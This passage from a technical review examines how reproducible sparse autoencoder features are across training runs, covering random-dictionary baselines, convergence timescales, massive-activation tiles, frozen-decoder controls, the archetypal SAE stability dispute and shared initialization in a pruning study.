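| 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.016 | 0.069 |

The random level also depends on the matching rule. Taking absolute cosines doubles the number of candidate directions, which raises the random level from 0.143 to 0.149. One-to-one pairing lowers it, because two features can't share a partner. On trained dictionaries, one-to-one pairing makes little difference. Paulo and Belrose found that the average best-match cosine was only slightly above the Hungarian (one-to-one) average and followed the same trends.

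Uniformly random directions can also be too easy a baseline to beat. If both dictionaries used only the same 50 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, their average best match would be about 0.53 by chance. A stricter baseline draws random directions with the same covariance as the real activations.

This problem barely affects match rates at a cutoff of 0.7. In 768 dimensions, the chance that a random direction reaches 0.7 is below one in $10^{100}$, so the 30% of features that two dictionaries shared on Llama 3 8B can't be chance matches between uniformly random directions. Averages such as the one Song and colleagues use do need the correction.

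### Reconstruction settles before the features do

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports every stability score next to the score of random dictionaries under the same metric. It also checks the decoder comparison in other ways, including one-to-one assignment, overlap in the tokens on which features are active, causal tests, and artificial data with known features.

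When SAEs were trained on a stored set of activations with limited compute, reconstruction could look converged while the similarity between decoders was within 1.5% of the random level (at most 0.145, if the random level is 0.143). Longer training made decoder directions agree more, but agreement in activity and function lagged behind. This fits Li's finding that many features with similar directions are not interchangeable when ablated.

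In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu followed the process over a long training run, using SAEs trained on 128-dimensional activations from a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113. The SAEs' reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The average best-match cosine between TopK dictionaries with different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and ended near 0.73, or 2.44 times the random level. (These figures imply a random level of 0.30, which is what 2,048 features would give in 128 dimensions.) A researcher who stopped training when the loss flattened would have concluded that the dictionaries had nothing in common.

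Unfinished training can also look like an effect of dictionary size. On layer 21 of Pythia-410M, features had seemed to become unstable once the dictionary exceeded a certain size relative to the effective rank of the activations. But Liu found that, with enough training, dictionaries from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank all reached similarity scores 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level.

Ratios of the similarity score to its random level are not comparable across models, because a lower random level allows a larger ratio. Pythia-410M has 1,024 dimensions, so the largest of those dictionaries had at most 10,240 features and a random level of at most 0.12. A score 4.7 times that level is at most about 0.57, which is lower than the arithmetic model's 0.73 even though the ratio is almost twice as high. Reporting the raw score with the random level avoids this confusion.

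Agreement between runs can also be high early in training and then fall. When Liu used resampling, which gives dead features new weights during training, the average similarity jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and then fell below the average for unmodified runs. One plausible reason is that common forms of resampling point dead features at badly reconstructed activations, and these may be similar in two runs on the same data. A single measurement at epoch 10 would have made resampling seem to fix instability.

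The loss can flatten early because the encoder has tens of thousands of directions to choose from and can reconstruct well by selecting a useful combination, even when most of those directions are still close to random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) observed that a JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its decoder directions had barely moved from their random starting points. Two runs at that stage have good reconstructions built mostly from their own random directions.

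On artificial data, where the true features are known, more training doesn't always solve this. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. Plascencia (2026, *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*) ran 200 fits on artificial data in which some features occur only together with others. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no fit recovered the full dictionary. The median cosine between learned and true features was 0.5 to 0.7.

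### Why ten pairs are not ten observations

Five seeds give ten pairs of dictionaries, but the ten agreement scores aren't independent, because each dictionary takes part in four of the pairs. Suppose four dictionaries agree with one another at 0.60, and a fifth, from an unusual training run, agrees with each of them at only 0.50. Six scores are then 0.60 and four are 0.50. The average is 0.56, and dividing the standard deviation by $\sqrt{10}$ gives a standard error of 0.016, but this calculation wrongly treats the four low scores as independent.

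A model for the agreement between dictionaries $i$ and $j$ makes this explicit:

$$s_{ij} = \mu + u_i + u_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $u_i$ is how much dictionary $i$ tends to agree with others, and $e_{ij}$ is particular to the pair. Averaged over all pairs of $n$ dictionaries, the score has variance

$$\frac{4\sigma_u^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{n(n-1)}$$

Only the second term shrinks with the number of pairs. In the example, the dictionary effects account for all the variation in the scores and $\sigma_u$ is about 0.045, so the correct standard error is 0.040, two and a half times the naive one. Scoring each pair in both directions would give 20 scores but add no new dictionaries. Comparing one reference dictionary with the four others gives a larger standard error, 0.050, because the reference's peculiarities affect every score.

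Some features recur far more readily than others, so a feature that has a match in one dictionary is more likely to have a match in another. In a test by the research group EleutherAI, 35% of one dictionary's features had no match in either of two others, compared with the 22% expected if matches were independent.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* treats scores from different pairs as dependent. One way to account for this dependence is to bootstrap whole dictionaries instead of pairs. The analyst must then leave out pairs that compare a dictionary with its own copy, since those agree perfectly.

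### One dominant direction and the most important features

Even a sound similarity score can mislead if the features compared are unusual. Researchers often study the features with the largest effect on the model, but Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in many models these features are less reproducible than others.

They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active features on the middle layers of ten language models. To measure a feature's importance, they set it to zero in the rebuilt activation and recorded how much worse the model predicted the next token. In five models, the 50 most important features recurred in another run only 5–11% of the time on average, compared with 47–63% for whole dictionaries. (The more detailed results below put the first range at 4–13%.)

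The similarity score misleads because of massive activations. On a few tokens, often the first of a text, a few entries of the activation are enormous. Most of the variance then lies along one direction, the first principal component (PC1).

| Model | Variance along PC1 | Whole dictionary recurs | Top 50 recur | Top 50 recur, PC1 removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 47% | 5.5% | 73% |
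| Pythia-160M | 93% | 49% | 13% | 83% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 63% | 6% | 92% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 96% | 62% | 4% | 95.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 48% | 6% | 99.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 58% | 87% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 58% | 92% | 94.5% |

The pattern also varies within a model. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 holds only 11% of the variance, 96% of the top 50 recur without any correction.

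To see how one direction can do this, let $v$ be PC1 and let the activation be $av$. A dictionary could represent it with one feature along $v$. It could also use two features that lean away from $v$ on opposite sides:

$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u, \qquad av = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-)$$

The direction $u$ is perpendicular to $v$ and cancels in the sum, so the dictionary can use any such $u$ and still reconstruct the activation exactly. If $\theta$ is 60 degrees and a second run replaces $u$ with a direction $u'$ perpendicular to both $u$ and $v$, the cosine between features of the two runs is $\cos^2 60° = 0.25$, so none of them match. Delisle and Tan call such features tiles and prove that a TopK SAE has infinitely many exact solutions of this kind.

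The tiles also look very important. Removing both features from the example loses the whole signal, a squared error of $a^2$. Removing just one also gives an error of $a^2$, three quarters of it along $u$, where the signal had no component. At 75 degrees, removing one gives an error of $3.7a^2$, which is more than removing both. Real models behave the same way. In four of them, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature outside PC1, and this reproduced 88–100% of the damage from removing the whole feature. GPT-2 dictionaries had about 65 tiles each, and tiles made up 94% of the top 50 features.

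As in the earlier example of the plane, an L1 penalty breaks the tie: the single aligned feature has a penalty of $|a|$, and the pair at 60 degrees has a penalty of $2|a|$. Adding this type of penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised recurrence among the top 50 from 6% to 95% and changed sparsity and reconstruction error by less than 1%. The explanation is probably incomplete, though, because features partly aligned with PC1 became more numerous under the penalty and still made up 73% of the top 50, but were much more reproducible.

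The same experiments bear on the disagreement over TopK and L1. Delisle and Tan compared the two in eight models, on live features, with about 60 active per token. L1 dictionaries had higher recurrence in all eight, for example 75% against 47% on GPT-2. This again supports Paulo and Belrose, at least for recurrence at a cutoff of 0.7.

Removing PC1 from the activations before training and adding it back to the output repairs the ranking, as the last column of the table shows. It does not make dictionaries more stable in general. On GPT-2, overall recurrence fell from 47% to 44%. For an existing dictionary, it is enough to drop features whose squared cosine with PC1 is 0.01 or more before ranking the rest. This excludes at most 4% of live features, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recur.

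The result also depends on how researchers measure importance. Excluding the first token of each text from the ranking raised GPT-2's figure from 5.5% to 70% with the same dictionaries. Replacing a feature's value with another of its positive values, rather than with zero, gave 83% on GPT-2 but only 27.5% on Pythia-1.4B.

Delisle and Tan give two kinds of interval, and only one includes uncertainty about new seeds. For GPT-2, resampling only the articles used for ranking gave an interval from 5.5% to 5.5%. A replication with ten seeds and slightly different settings resampled seeds and articles together. Its intervals were 5.0–8.1% for ordinary SAEs and 58.8–69.1% with PC1 removed, a gap far too large for seed variation to explain.

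PC1 distorts reconstruction scores as well. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance and the SAE rebuilds PC1 almost perfectly, then

$$\text{error outside PC1} \approx \frac{\text{total error}}{1 - w_1}$$

with both errors given as shares of the variance in question. The Qwen SAEs left only 0.037% of the total variance unexplained. Since just 0.11% of the variance lies outside PC1, that amounts to 33% of everything else in the activations.

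### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

If an SAE can reconstruct well with nearly random directions, its other scores may not require learned features either. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with three handicapped versions of ordinary SAEs:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, and only the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder keeps random weights, so that only its activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
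- The soft-frozen decoder may learn, but each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

They trained these alongside normal SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, and compared them on several standard measures. Sparse probing asks how well a single feature can identify a concept such as sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing swaps feature values to change one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, while leaving other facts alone. These are the BatchTopK results for layer 12 of Gemma, with standard deviations over three seeds:

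| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 ± 0.001 | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 ± 0.001 | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 ± 0.004 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.554 ± 0.028 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 ± 0.004 | 0.638 ± 0.013 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |

The soft-frozen version had an explanation score of 0.88 and the trained one 0.90, in a single run with 200 features each. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that current metrics are not enough to show that features are meaningful.

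"Match" overstates what their own tests show. Using one-sided Welch t-tests on three seeds, they found trained SAEs significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The remaining 19 comparisons don't establish equality, because tests on three seeds can detect only large gaps. Given the spreads in the table, a trained SAE would have had to beat the soft-frozen one in editing by about 0.08 to reach significance. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, finds that several metrics in SAEBench, the standard evaluation suite for SAEs, vary considerably when rerun on the same SAE and discriminate poorly between better and worse SAEs, which is another reason for caution about small gaps.

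The editing scores at the other two sites contain almost no information. The score averages success at changing the target fact with success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. Every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.48 and 0.54 at these two sites. One frozen SAE that had failed completely, with an explained variance of zero, got 0.485.

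The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 lets each direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random start. Among 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given target typically starts about 85 degrees away. Turning can bring it within 48 degrees, a cosine of 0.67, which is just below the usual cutoff for a match. The fully frozen decoder, a cleaner test, came close to the trained SAE in probing but fell well behind in reconstruction and editing.

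Random features do clearly worse on some tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) matches equivalent terms by comparing which SAE features are active on them, with more weight on rare features. It compares a trained SAE with a random encoder of the same width, 131,072 features, and the same average number of active ones. On three biomedical tasks, the trained SAE led by 0.10 to 0.13 in mean reciprocal rank, a score that equals 1 when the right answer always comes first. The random encoder did worse than using the raw activations directly. (The two were not perfectly matched, since 11% of the random features were never active on the calibration sample.)

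### What each random baseline tests

| Baseline | What is random | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary | Every direction, with no training | Whether two dictionaries agree more than unrelated ones would |
| Frozen dictionary | The decoder or the encoder, while the rest trains on real activations | Whether a good score requires learned features |
| Random model | The language model's weights, while the SAE trains normally | Whether a score depends on what the model has learned |

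A score that passes one test may still fail the others. Two SAEs trained on a random model could agree far more than random dictionaries do, because both learned from the same activations. Their agreement would be real but unrelated to language learning. When Gerasimov and colleagues ran this control on GPT-2, their stability measure sharply separated the trained model from the random one.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that explanation scores can fail the same test and offers two possible reasons. Text may already consist of sparse, overlapping patterns that a random network largely preserves, or the random network may create such patterns itself. If the first reason is right, a feature from a random model can describe something real about the text, and its high explanation score is misleading only as evidence about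 the model's training.

To tell whether fine-tuning changed a model's features, a team needs to know how many features would go unmatched if nothing had changed. The team can get this number by comparing dictionaries trained on two identical copies of a model, but not from any of these three baselines.

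## Shared starting weights and the stability of archetypal SAEs

Two dictionaries can also agree because they started from the same weights. In the extreme case, two untrained dictionaries with identical weights have a similarity of 1, although neither has learned anything. This possibility is central to a dispute about archetypal SAEs, which *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposed to reduce disagreement between runs.

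### Features as mixtures of cluster centres

The decoder directions of an ordinary SAE can point anywhere. Fel and colleagues instead required every direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with no negative weights. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the data, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. They took the idea from archetypal analysis, a statistical method that Cutler and Breiman introduced in 1994.

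It isn't practical to learn a weight for every feature on each of hundreds of millions of activations. Fel and colleagues therefore grouped the activations with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and kept only the 32,000 cluster centres. If the rows of $C$ are the cluster centres and the rows of $D$ are the decoder directions, then

$$D = WC$$

The entries in each row of $W$ are nonnegative and sum to one. A row with entries 0.7 and 0.3 followed by zeros gives a feature that is 70% the first centre and 30% the second. Training adjusts $W$ and the encoder but keeps $C$ fixed.

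Cluster centres are averages, so they are less extreme than the activations they summarise, and their hull misses the outer part of the data. The relaxed version adds a bounded correction to each feature:

$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad \lVert \Lambda_i \rVert \le \delta$$

Either version works with any of the usual sparsity rules. Fel and colleagues mostly combined the relaxed version with TopK.

### The original claim

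They trained dictionaries on activations from five vision models, using the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet. Their stability score is the average cosine after Hungarian matching, over four runs with different seeds. These are the results for DINOv2 with 2,000 features:

| Method | Explained variance | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| L1 SAE | 0.839 | 0.710 |
| TopK SAE | 0.895 | 0.542 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.899 | 0.539 |
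| Convex NMF | 0.555 | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.893 | 0.927 |

Convex NMF is an older method that also builds its directions from averages of the data. The archetypal SAE matched its stability and reconstructed activations about as well as the TopK SAE, which is an impressive combination. (In a blog post, *Archetypal SAEs* (2025), the same authors say that a score of 0.4 or 0.5 means that retraining replaces almost half of the concepts. It could also mean that every feature turned by about 60 degrees.)

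Fel and colleagues give a reason to expect this. The gradient that updates an ordinary dictionary has two parts. One pulls each feature towards the activations on which it is active. The other depends on the current dictionary, and therefore on its starting weights. If the second part dominates, features can drift to places that are unrelated to the data and differ between runs. Keeping features inside the hull should prevent this.

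However, the hull doesn't rule out any direction if the data have zero mean and the cluster centres span the space. Suppose three centres of equal length lie at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The triangle between them contains the origin, so a mixture of them can have any direction. For example, an equal mix of the second and third has a direction of 180 degrees and half their length. The same holds in 768 dimensions, because the average of the centres, weighted by cluster size, is the data mean. The constraint then limits only a feature's length, and the SAE can compensate for a short feature by activating it more strongly. The constraint may still change the course of training.

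They also prove a bound. If $A$ and $A'$ are two datasets that differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and $k$ is here the number of features, then

$$\lVert D - D' \rVert_F \le \sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon + 2\sqrt{k}\,\min\big(\lVert A \rVert_F, \lVert A' \rVert_F\big)$$

With identical data, the first term is zero, but the second is still at least as large as the distance between any two dictionaries in the hull. The bound therefore holds even for dictionaries that have nothing in common. Fel and colleagues describe the guarantee as loose, so the case for stability depends on the experiments.

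### Identical decoders before training

In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found a problem with the experiments' starting weights. The published pseudocode initializes $W$ as the identity matrix and $\Lambda$ at zero, so each feature starts equal to the cluster centre with the same index. Runs that share their cluster centres therefore have identical decoders before training. The ordinary SAEs in the same comparison started from different random weights.

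The archetypal runs differed in their encoder weights and data order, but these can affect the decoder only through training. So the gap between 0.542 and 0.927 reflects both the new constraint in the archetypal runs and the removal of one source of randomness.

Brzozowski and Chung tabulate which sources three studies varied:

| Study | Starting decoder weights | Data order |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Varied | Fixed |
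| Song and colleagues | Varied | Fixed |
| Fel and colleagues, archetypal SAEs | Fixed | Varied |

Classifying the study by Song and colleagues required reading its code. The script sets the overall random state once, before any training, and then gives each SAE its own seed for its weights. All three studies report agreement "across seeds", but the first two measure sensitivity to starting weights and the third mainly measures sensitivity to data order, so their scores are not comparable even where the matching rule is the same.

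### Separating the constraint from the start

To find out which change mattered, Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of SAEs under four conditions. For vision, they used Fel and colleagues' public example notebook, with DINOv2 activations from images of rabbits. For language, they used the residual stream after layer 6 of Pythia-160M. Distance here is one minus the average cosine similarity after Hungarian matching, so zero means perfect agreement.

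| Condition | Vision: distance | Vision: explained variance | Language: distance | Language: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Archetypal, constraint switched off | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |
| Ordinary TopK, started from cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

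In a repeat of the original comparison, the archetypal SAE again looks more stable than a randomly started TopK SAE, but the two differ in both their starting weights and the constraint.

When the ordinary SAE starts from the same cluster centres as the archetypal SAE, the two differ only in the constraint. The archetypal SAE then has the larger distance in both settings (0.243 against 0.068, and 0.170 against 0.112), so the constraint made these dictionaries less stable. The archetypal SAE also reconstructs activations less well.

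For ordinary SAEs, replacing random starting weights with cluster centres cut the distance from 0.433 to 0.068 in vision and from 0.200 to 0.112 in language. The cluster centres are both shared between runs and derived from the data. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that they already lie in dense regions, so features have less far to move and data order matters less. The four conditions don't include the two tests that would help separate the effects of sharing and of using the data. Giving two runs the same random weights would test sharing alone. Running k-means separately for each run, with its own seed, would test whether data-derived weights help when they aren't shared.

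The condition with the constraint switched off adds no independent evidence because it is an ordinary TopK SAE with the same start. It freezes $W$, removes the bound on $\Lambda$ and lets each feature move freely from its cluster centre. The identical numbers only confirm that the two implementations agree.

Each distance comes from a single pair of dictionaries, so how much it would vary with new pairs is unknown. The differences in vision are large, but the one between 0.200 and 0.170 in language could easily be due to chance. The notebook is also a much smaller experiment than the published one. Its SAEs explained 54–57% of the variance, compared with 89% in the paper, and its archetypal distance of 0.243 is more than three times the published equivalent of 0.073.

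### Stability and stabilization

Brzozowski and Chung distinguish two properties that could both be called "stability". Dictionaries are stable if separately trained runs agree at the end of training. They stabilize if runs that began from different starting weights move towards the same dictionary as they train.

Fixing every seed trivially gives perfect stability. Runs that share starting weights begin at a distance of zero, so their final distance measures how strongly the remaining sources of randomness separate them. This is useful to know, and sharing starting weights can help when comparing two models, as the next section explains. But a small final distance doesn't show that training would lead other starting weights to the same features. Researchers often treat a feature that reappears as more likely to be real. This inference needs stabilization, because if unrelated starts end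 in the same place, something in the activations must have brought them there.

We can check this by plotting the distance between two runs throughout training. Brzozowski and Chung did this on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with 4,096 features, $k = 20$ and 50 million tokens. They measured distance every 100 steps with nearest-neighbour matching.

- Ordinary TopK SAEs with different random weights started far apart and fell steadily to a distance of about 0.17.
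- Archetypal SAEs with the usual shared start stayed at zero throughout.
- Archetypal SAEs with random $W$ and $\Lambda$ started at about 0.88 and fell to about 0.35.

A distance of 0.88 is close to the 0.87 expected between two unrelated random dictionaries of this size, as calculated in the previous section. So the archetypal runs with random starts did stabilize, but more slowly than the ordinary ones, even though they shared their cluster centres.

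The table has no archetypal SAEs with different starting weights, and the curves have no ordinary SAEs with shared ones, so neither experiment covers all four combinations. Still, the archetypal constraint increased the distance in all three comparisons where both kinds of SAE had the same type of start, shared or different.

The curves can't show where the runs would have ended with more training. Liu found that dictionaries can keep converging long after their reconstruction loss has levelled off, and Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that longer training might change the ranking. The flat line at zero is also hard to reconcile with the distance of 0.170 in the table, since both describe archetypal SAEs with a shared start on the same layer. The two experiments used different text, training lengths and matching rules, which may explain the discrepancy, but a shared start clearly doesn't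 guarantee that runs stay together.

### Cosines and a mean far from zero

Brzozowski and Chung's second objection concerns the similarity score. Cosine similarity compares directions from the origin. If the activations have a large mean $\mu$, every cluster centre contains that mean, so the centres all point in a somewhat similar direction. Brzozowski and Chung compare the centres to stars in a distant galaxy, which appear close together from Earth however far apart they are.

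Let two features be $\mu + a$ and $\mu + b$, where $a$ and $b$ have length $r$ and are perpendicular to $\mu$. If the cosine between $a$ and $b$ is $x$, the cosine between the features is

$$c + (1 - c)\,x, \qquad c = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + r^2}$$

Two features with nothing in common except the mean ($x = 0$) would therefore score $c$ instead of zero.

When Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean before clustering, the average cosine between different cluster centres fell from 0.362 to 0.002 in the language setting and from 0.298 to −0.001 in vision. By the formula, the mean needs to be only about three quarters as long as the typical deviation from it to produce an average cosine of 0.362.

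They conclude that the offset makes features look closer by 0.30 to 0.36. That is right for unrelated features but too high for similar ones. With $c = 0.362$, the offset raises a cosine of 0.5 to 0.68, but a cosine of 0.9 only to 0.94. If the published DINOv2 features had the same offset as the rabbit cluster centres, centring would lower the archetypal score from 0.927 to about 0.90. The mean probably explains little of the original result compared with the shared starting weights.

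The published scores may not have this problem at all. Fel and colleagues state that they standardized the data, which means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Brzozowski and Chung found neither step in the public notebook or in the accompanying software library. This establishes how the example code works, but not necessarily how Fel and colleagues produced the numbers in the paper. (Brzozowski and Chung prefer to subtract the mean and stop there. Rescaling each coordinate changes the angles between features in a way that depends on the choice of axes, which they consider arbitrary in a language model's residual stream.)

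The objection about starting weights doesn't depend on whether the activations are centred, because identical decoders are at distance zero either way. Both the four-condition table and the training curves use centred activations.

### How far the result extends

The ablation covers one class of images and one layer of one small language model. Brzozowski and Chung took most settings from the reference code and did not sweep over them, so archetypal SAEs might be more stable with another sparsity level, dictionary size or bound $\delta$. The runs behind their training curves also used only 4,096 cluster centres for 4,096 features. Fel and colleagues used 32,000 centres, usually for 3,840 features on DINOv2, so each feature could combine many more centres.

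Fel and colleagues do not appear to have replied to the critique. Before it came out, several of them had used the method again in *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) to train a dictionary of 32,000 features on DINOv2. They wrote that the constraint "yields reproducible, geometrically faithful dictionaries". They also described this dictionary as randomly initialized, unlike the one in the earlier pseudocode. Training a second one from different random values, with newly computed cluster centres, would directly test whether the constraint stabilizes dictionaries at full scale.

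Archetypal SAEs may have other advantages. In one of the original tests, Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and checked how accurately a single feature could detect each object. On DINOv2, archetypal SAEs reached 95%, TopK SAEs 81% and k-means alone 77%. Brzozowski and Chung don't rule out such benefits. An ordinary SAE initialized from cluster centres would be the right control here too, since that initialization could explain some of the gain.

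In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung propose a remedy of their own. They noticed that the dot product between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors tends to be near either one or zero, and that features near zero are less likely to turn up in a second dictionary. Their method forces the product to equal one. If $d$ is the decoder vector and $v$ is a vector that training can adjust freely, the encoder vector is

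$$w = v + \frac{1 - v \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert^2}\, d$$

Multiplying both sides by $d$ confirms that $w \cdot d = 1$.

They tested this on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 features and again plotted the distance between runs over training. Aligned TopK SAEs were closer together than ordinary ones, and the gap opened early and kept widening. This is better evidence of stabilization than a final score. But aligned training also removes nearly all dead features, which match poorly between seeds. A comparison restricted to live features would show how much of the improvement comes from removing dead ones.

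Starting weights can also affect agreement without being shared between runs. Under "tied initialization", each SAE's decoder starts as the transpose of its own encoder, but every run still draws new random weights. When Jedryszek and Crook combined this with fixed-length decoder directions on images of handwritten digits, the proportion of features with a match above 0.7 rose from 4% to 48%. Under their stricter definition, which also requires the encoders to match, it rose only from 0% to 2%.

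## Comparing a model with its pruned copy

Pruning sets some of a language model's weights to zero so that the model takes fewer resources to run. Borobia and colleagues studied how pruning affects a model's features. Shared starting weights probably explain one of their main results.

They pruned Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B with two methods. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. Wanda also uses the typical size of each weight's input, so it keeps a small weight that multiplies a large input. They removed between 0 and 60% of the weights, testing all six levels only on Gemma 3 1B. For each condition, they trained three to five dictionaries with different seeds. They matched features by mutual nearest neighbours, with the usual cutoff of 0.7.

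Two dictionaries of the same model matched on only 1.1% to 3.9% of their features, while a dictionary of the original model and one of a lightly pruned copy matched on 50% to 80%. Borobia and colleagues take this 18-fold to 29-fold gap as proof that they measured a real effect of pruning and not noise from the seeds.

### Why pruning can't explain the gap

Two dictionaries trained on the same model differ only because of randomness in dictionary training. If one is trained on a pruned copy instead, pruning adds another source of difference, which should lower the match rate. Something else must have raised it, most likely the starting weights.

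| | Same starting weights | Different starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Missing | 1.1–3.9% |
| Original and pruned copy | 50–80% (inferred) | Missing |

Borobia and colleagues use seed 0 as the reference for comparisons across conditions, which suggests that they compared the seed-0 dictionaries of the original model and its pruned copy. These dictionaries have the same shape, so the same seed would normally give them identical starting weights, and perhaps the same data order. The shared start is inferred from that description and from the match rates. Without it, it is hard to explain why the dictionaries of a model and its pruned copy would match about 20 times more than dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds.

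A little algebra shows that the gap would be weak evidence for a pruning effect in any case. Let $a$ be the match rate for one model with different starting weights, $b$ the rate for one model with the same starting weights, and $q$ the fraction of matches that remain after pruning. The reported gap is then

$$\frac{q\,b}{a}$$

If pruning does no damage, $q$ is 1 and the gap is at its largest. The gap shrinks as pruning changes the features more.

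In earlier work, Brzozowski and Chung traced much of the stability of archetypal SAEs to the same problem, a shared initialization. Balagansky and colleagues matched features between adjacent layers of Gemma 2 using Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose suspected that a shared initialization had affected this result too. DeepMind's interpretability team then told them that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, so the matches probably depend on that choice.

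Filling the lower-right cell of the table should require no new training, because Borobia and colleagues already have several seeds per condition. They could compare seed 0 of the original model with seed 1 of the pruned copy. If the result were also 1% to 4%, the shared start would account for nearly all of the gap. The low baseline would make it harder to learn about pruning from this cell. Suppose $b$ is 90% and pruning lowers it to 60%. The same proportional loss would lower a baseline of 2.4% to 1.6%, or from 221 matches to 147 in a dictionary of 9,216 features.

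Longer training might raise that baseline. The unpruned models' dictionaries left 36% to 41% of the variance unexplained, and Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries overlapped far more, even under a stricter matching rule.

The upper-left cell would show how high the 50–80% match rate could be without pruning. If two dictionaries of the original model with the same starting weights but different data orders match on 80%, light pruning may have had no visible effect. If they match on 99%, most of the shortfall is due to pruning. This control works only if the pruning comparison also varied the data order. If the order was fixed, the same-model runs would be identical apart from rounding, and a better control would be a copy of the model with a trivial change, such as one weight in a million removed. Training can amplify tiny differences, as in Jordan's experiments, so even a harmless change might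 reduce the number of matches.

### Do rare features survive pruning?

Borobia and colleagues also sorted features into five groups by how often they are active. On Llama, the rarest fifth matched far more often than the most active fifth:

| Pruning | Rarest fifth | Most active fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 30% of weights removed | 95.7% | 56.5% |
| Wanda, 50% removed | 91.3% | 22.9% |
| Magnitude, 50% removed | 77.2% | 1.5% |

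In 11 of the 17 pruned conditions, the match rate fell at every step from the rarest group of features to the most active. The paper concludes that pruning destroys generic features and preserves specialized ones.

Comparisons between different starting weights show roughly the opposite. Paulo and Belrose found that the most active features tended to have a counterpart in all eight other dictionaries and the least active features tended to have none, though some unmatched features were very active. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features were less active than stable ones.

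A shared start could produce this reversal. The following is a hypothesis, and nobody appears to have tested it on these dictionaries. For one activation, the gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to a feature's decoder direction $d_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial d_j}\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 = -2\,z_j\,(h-\hat h)$$

A feature's gradient is zero whenever the feature is inactive, so a rare feature gets few updates and may stay near its random starting direction. If both dictionaries started with that same direction, the feature will match regardless of how pruning changed the model.

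It doesn't have to stay very near. Suppose that a feature keeps a cosine of $c$ with its starting direction in both runs, and that the parts that moved have a cosine of $x$ with each other. The cosine between the two trained features is

$$c^2 + (1-c^2)\,x$$

If the movements have nothing in common, $x$ is zero and the features still match as long as $c$ is at least 0.84.

Trained features can stay that close. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, reports a matched cosine of 0.895 between the random starting decoder and the trained decoder of an SAE with 2,048 features on Pythia-160M. Two such dictionaries with a common start would agree at about 0.80 without having learned anything in common. In the JumpReLU run that Korznikov and colleagues examined, most decoder directions still had cosines of around 0.8 or more with their starting points after 10% of training. Their settings imply that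 this was about 12,000 steps, which is as long as the Llama dictionaries in the pruning study trained in total. (The batch sizes and learning rates may have differed.)

One reason for doubt is that Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales the updates to each weight, so a feature active in nearly every batch could move about as fast as one active a hundred times more often.

A quick first test would be to measure each feature's cosine similarity with its starting direction. If the surviving rare features hardly moved, their survival is not evidence about the effect of pruning. A second test is to repeat the analysis with different seeds for the two models. If rare features still match best, the shared starting point is not the explanation.

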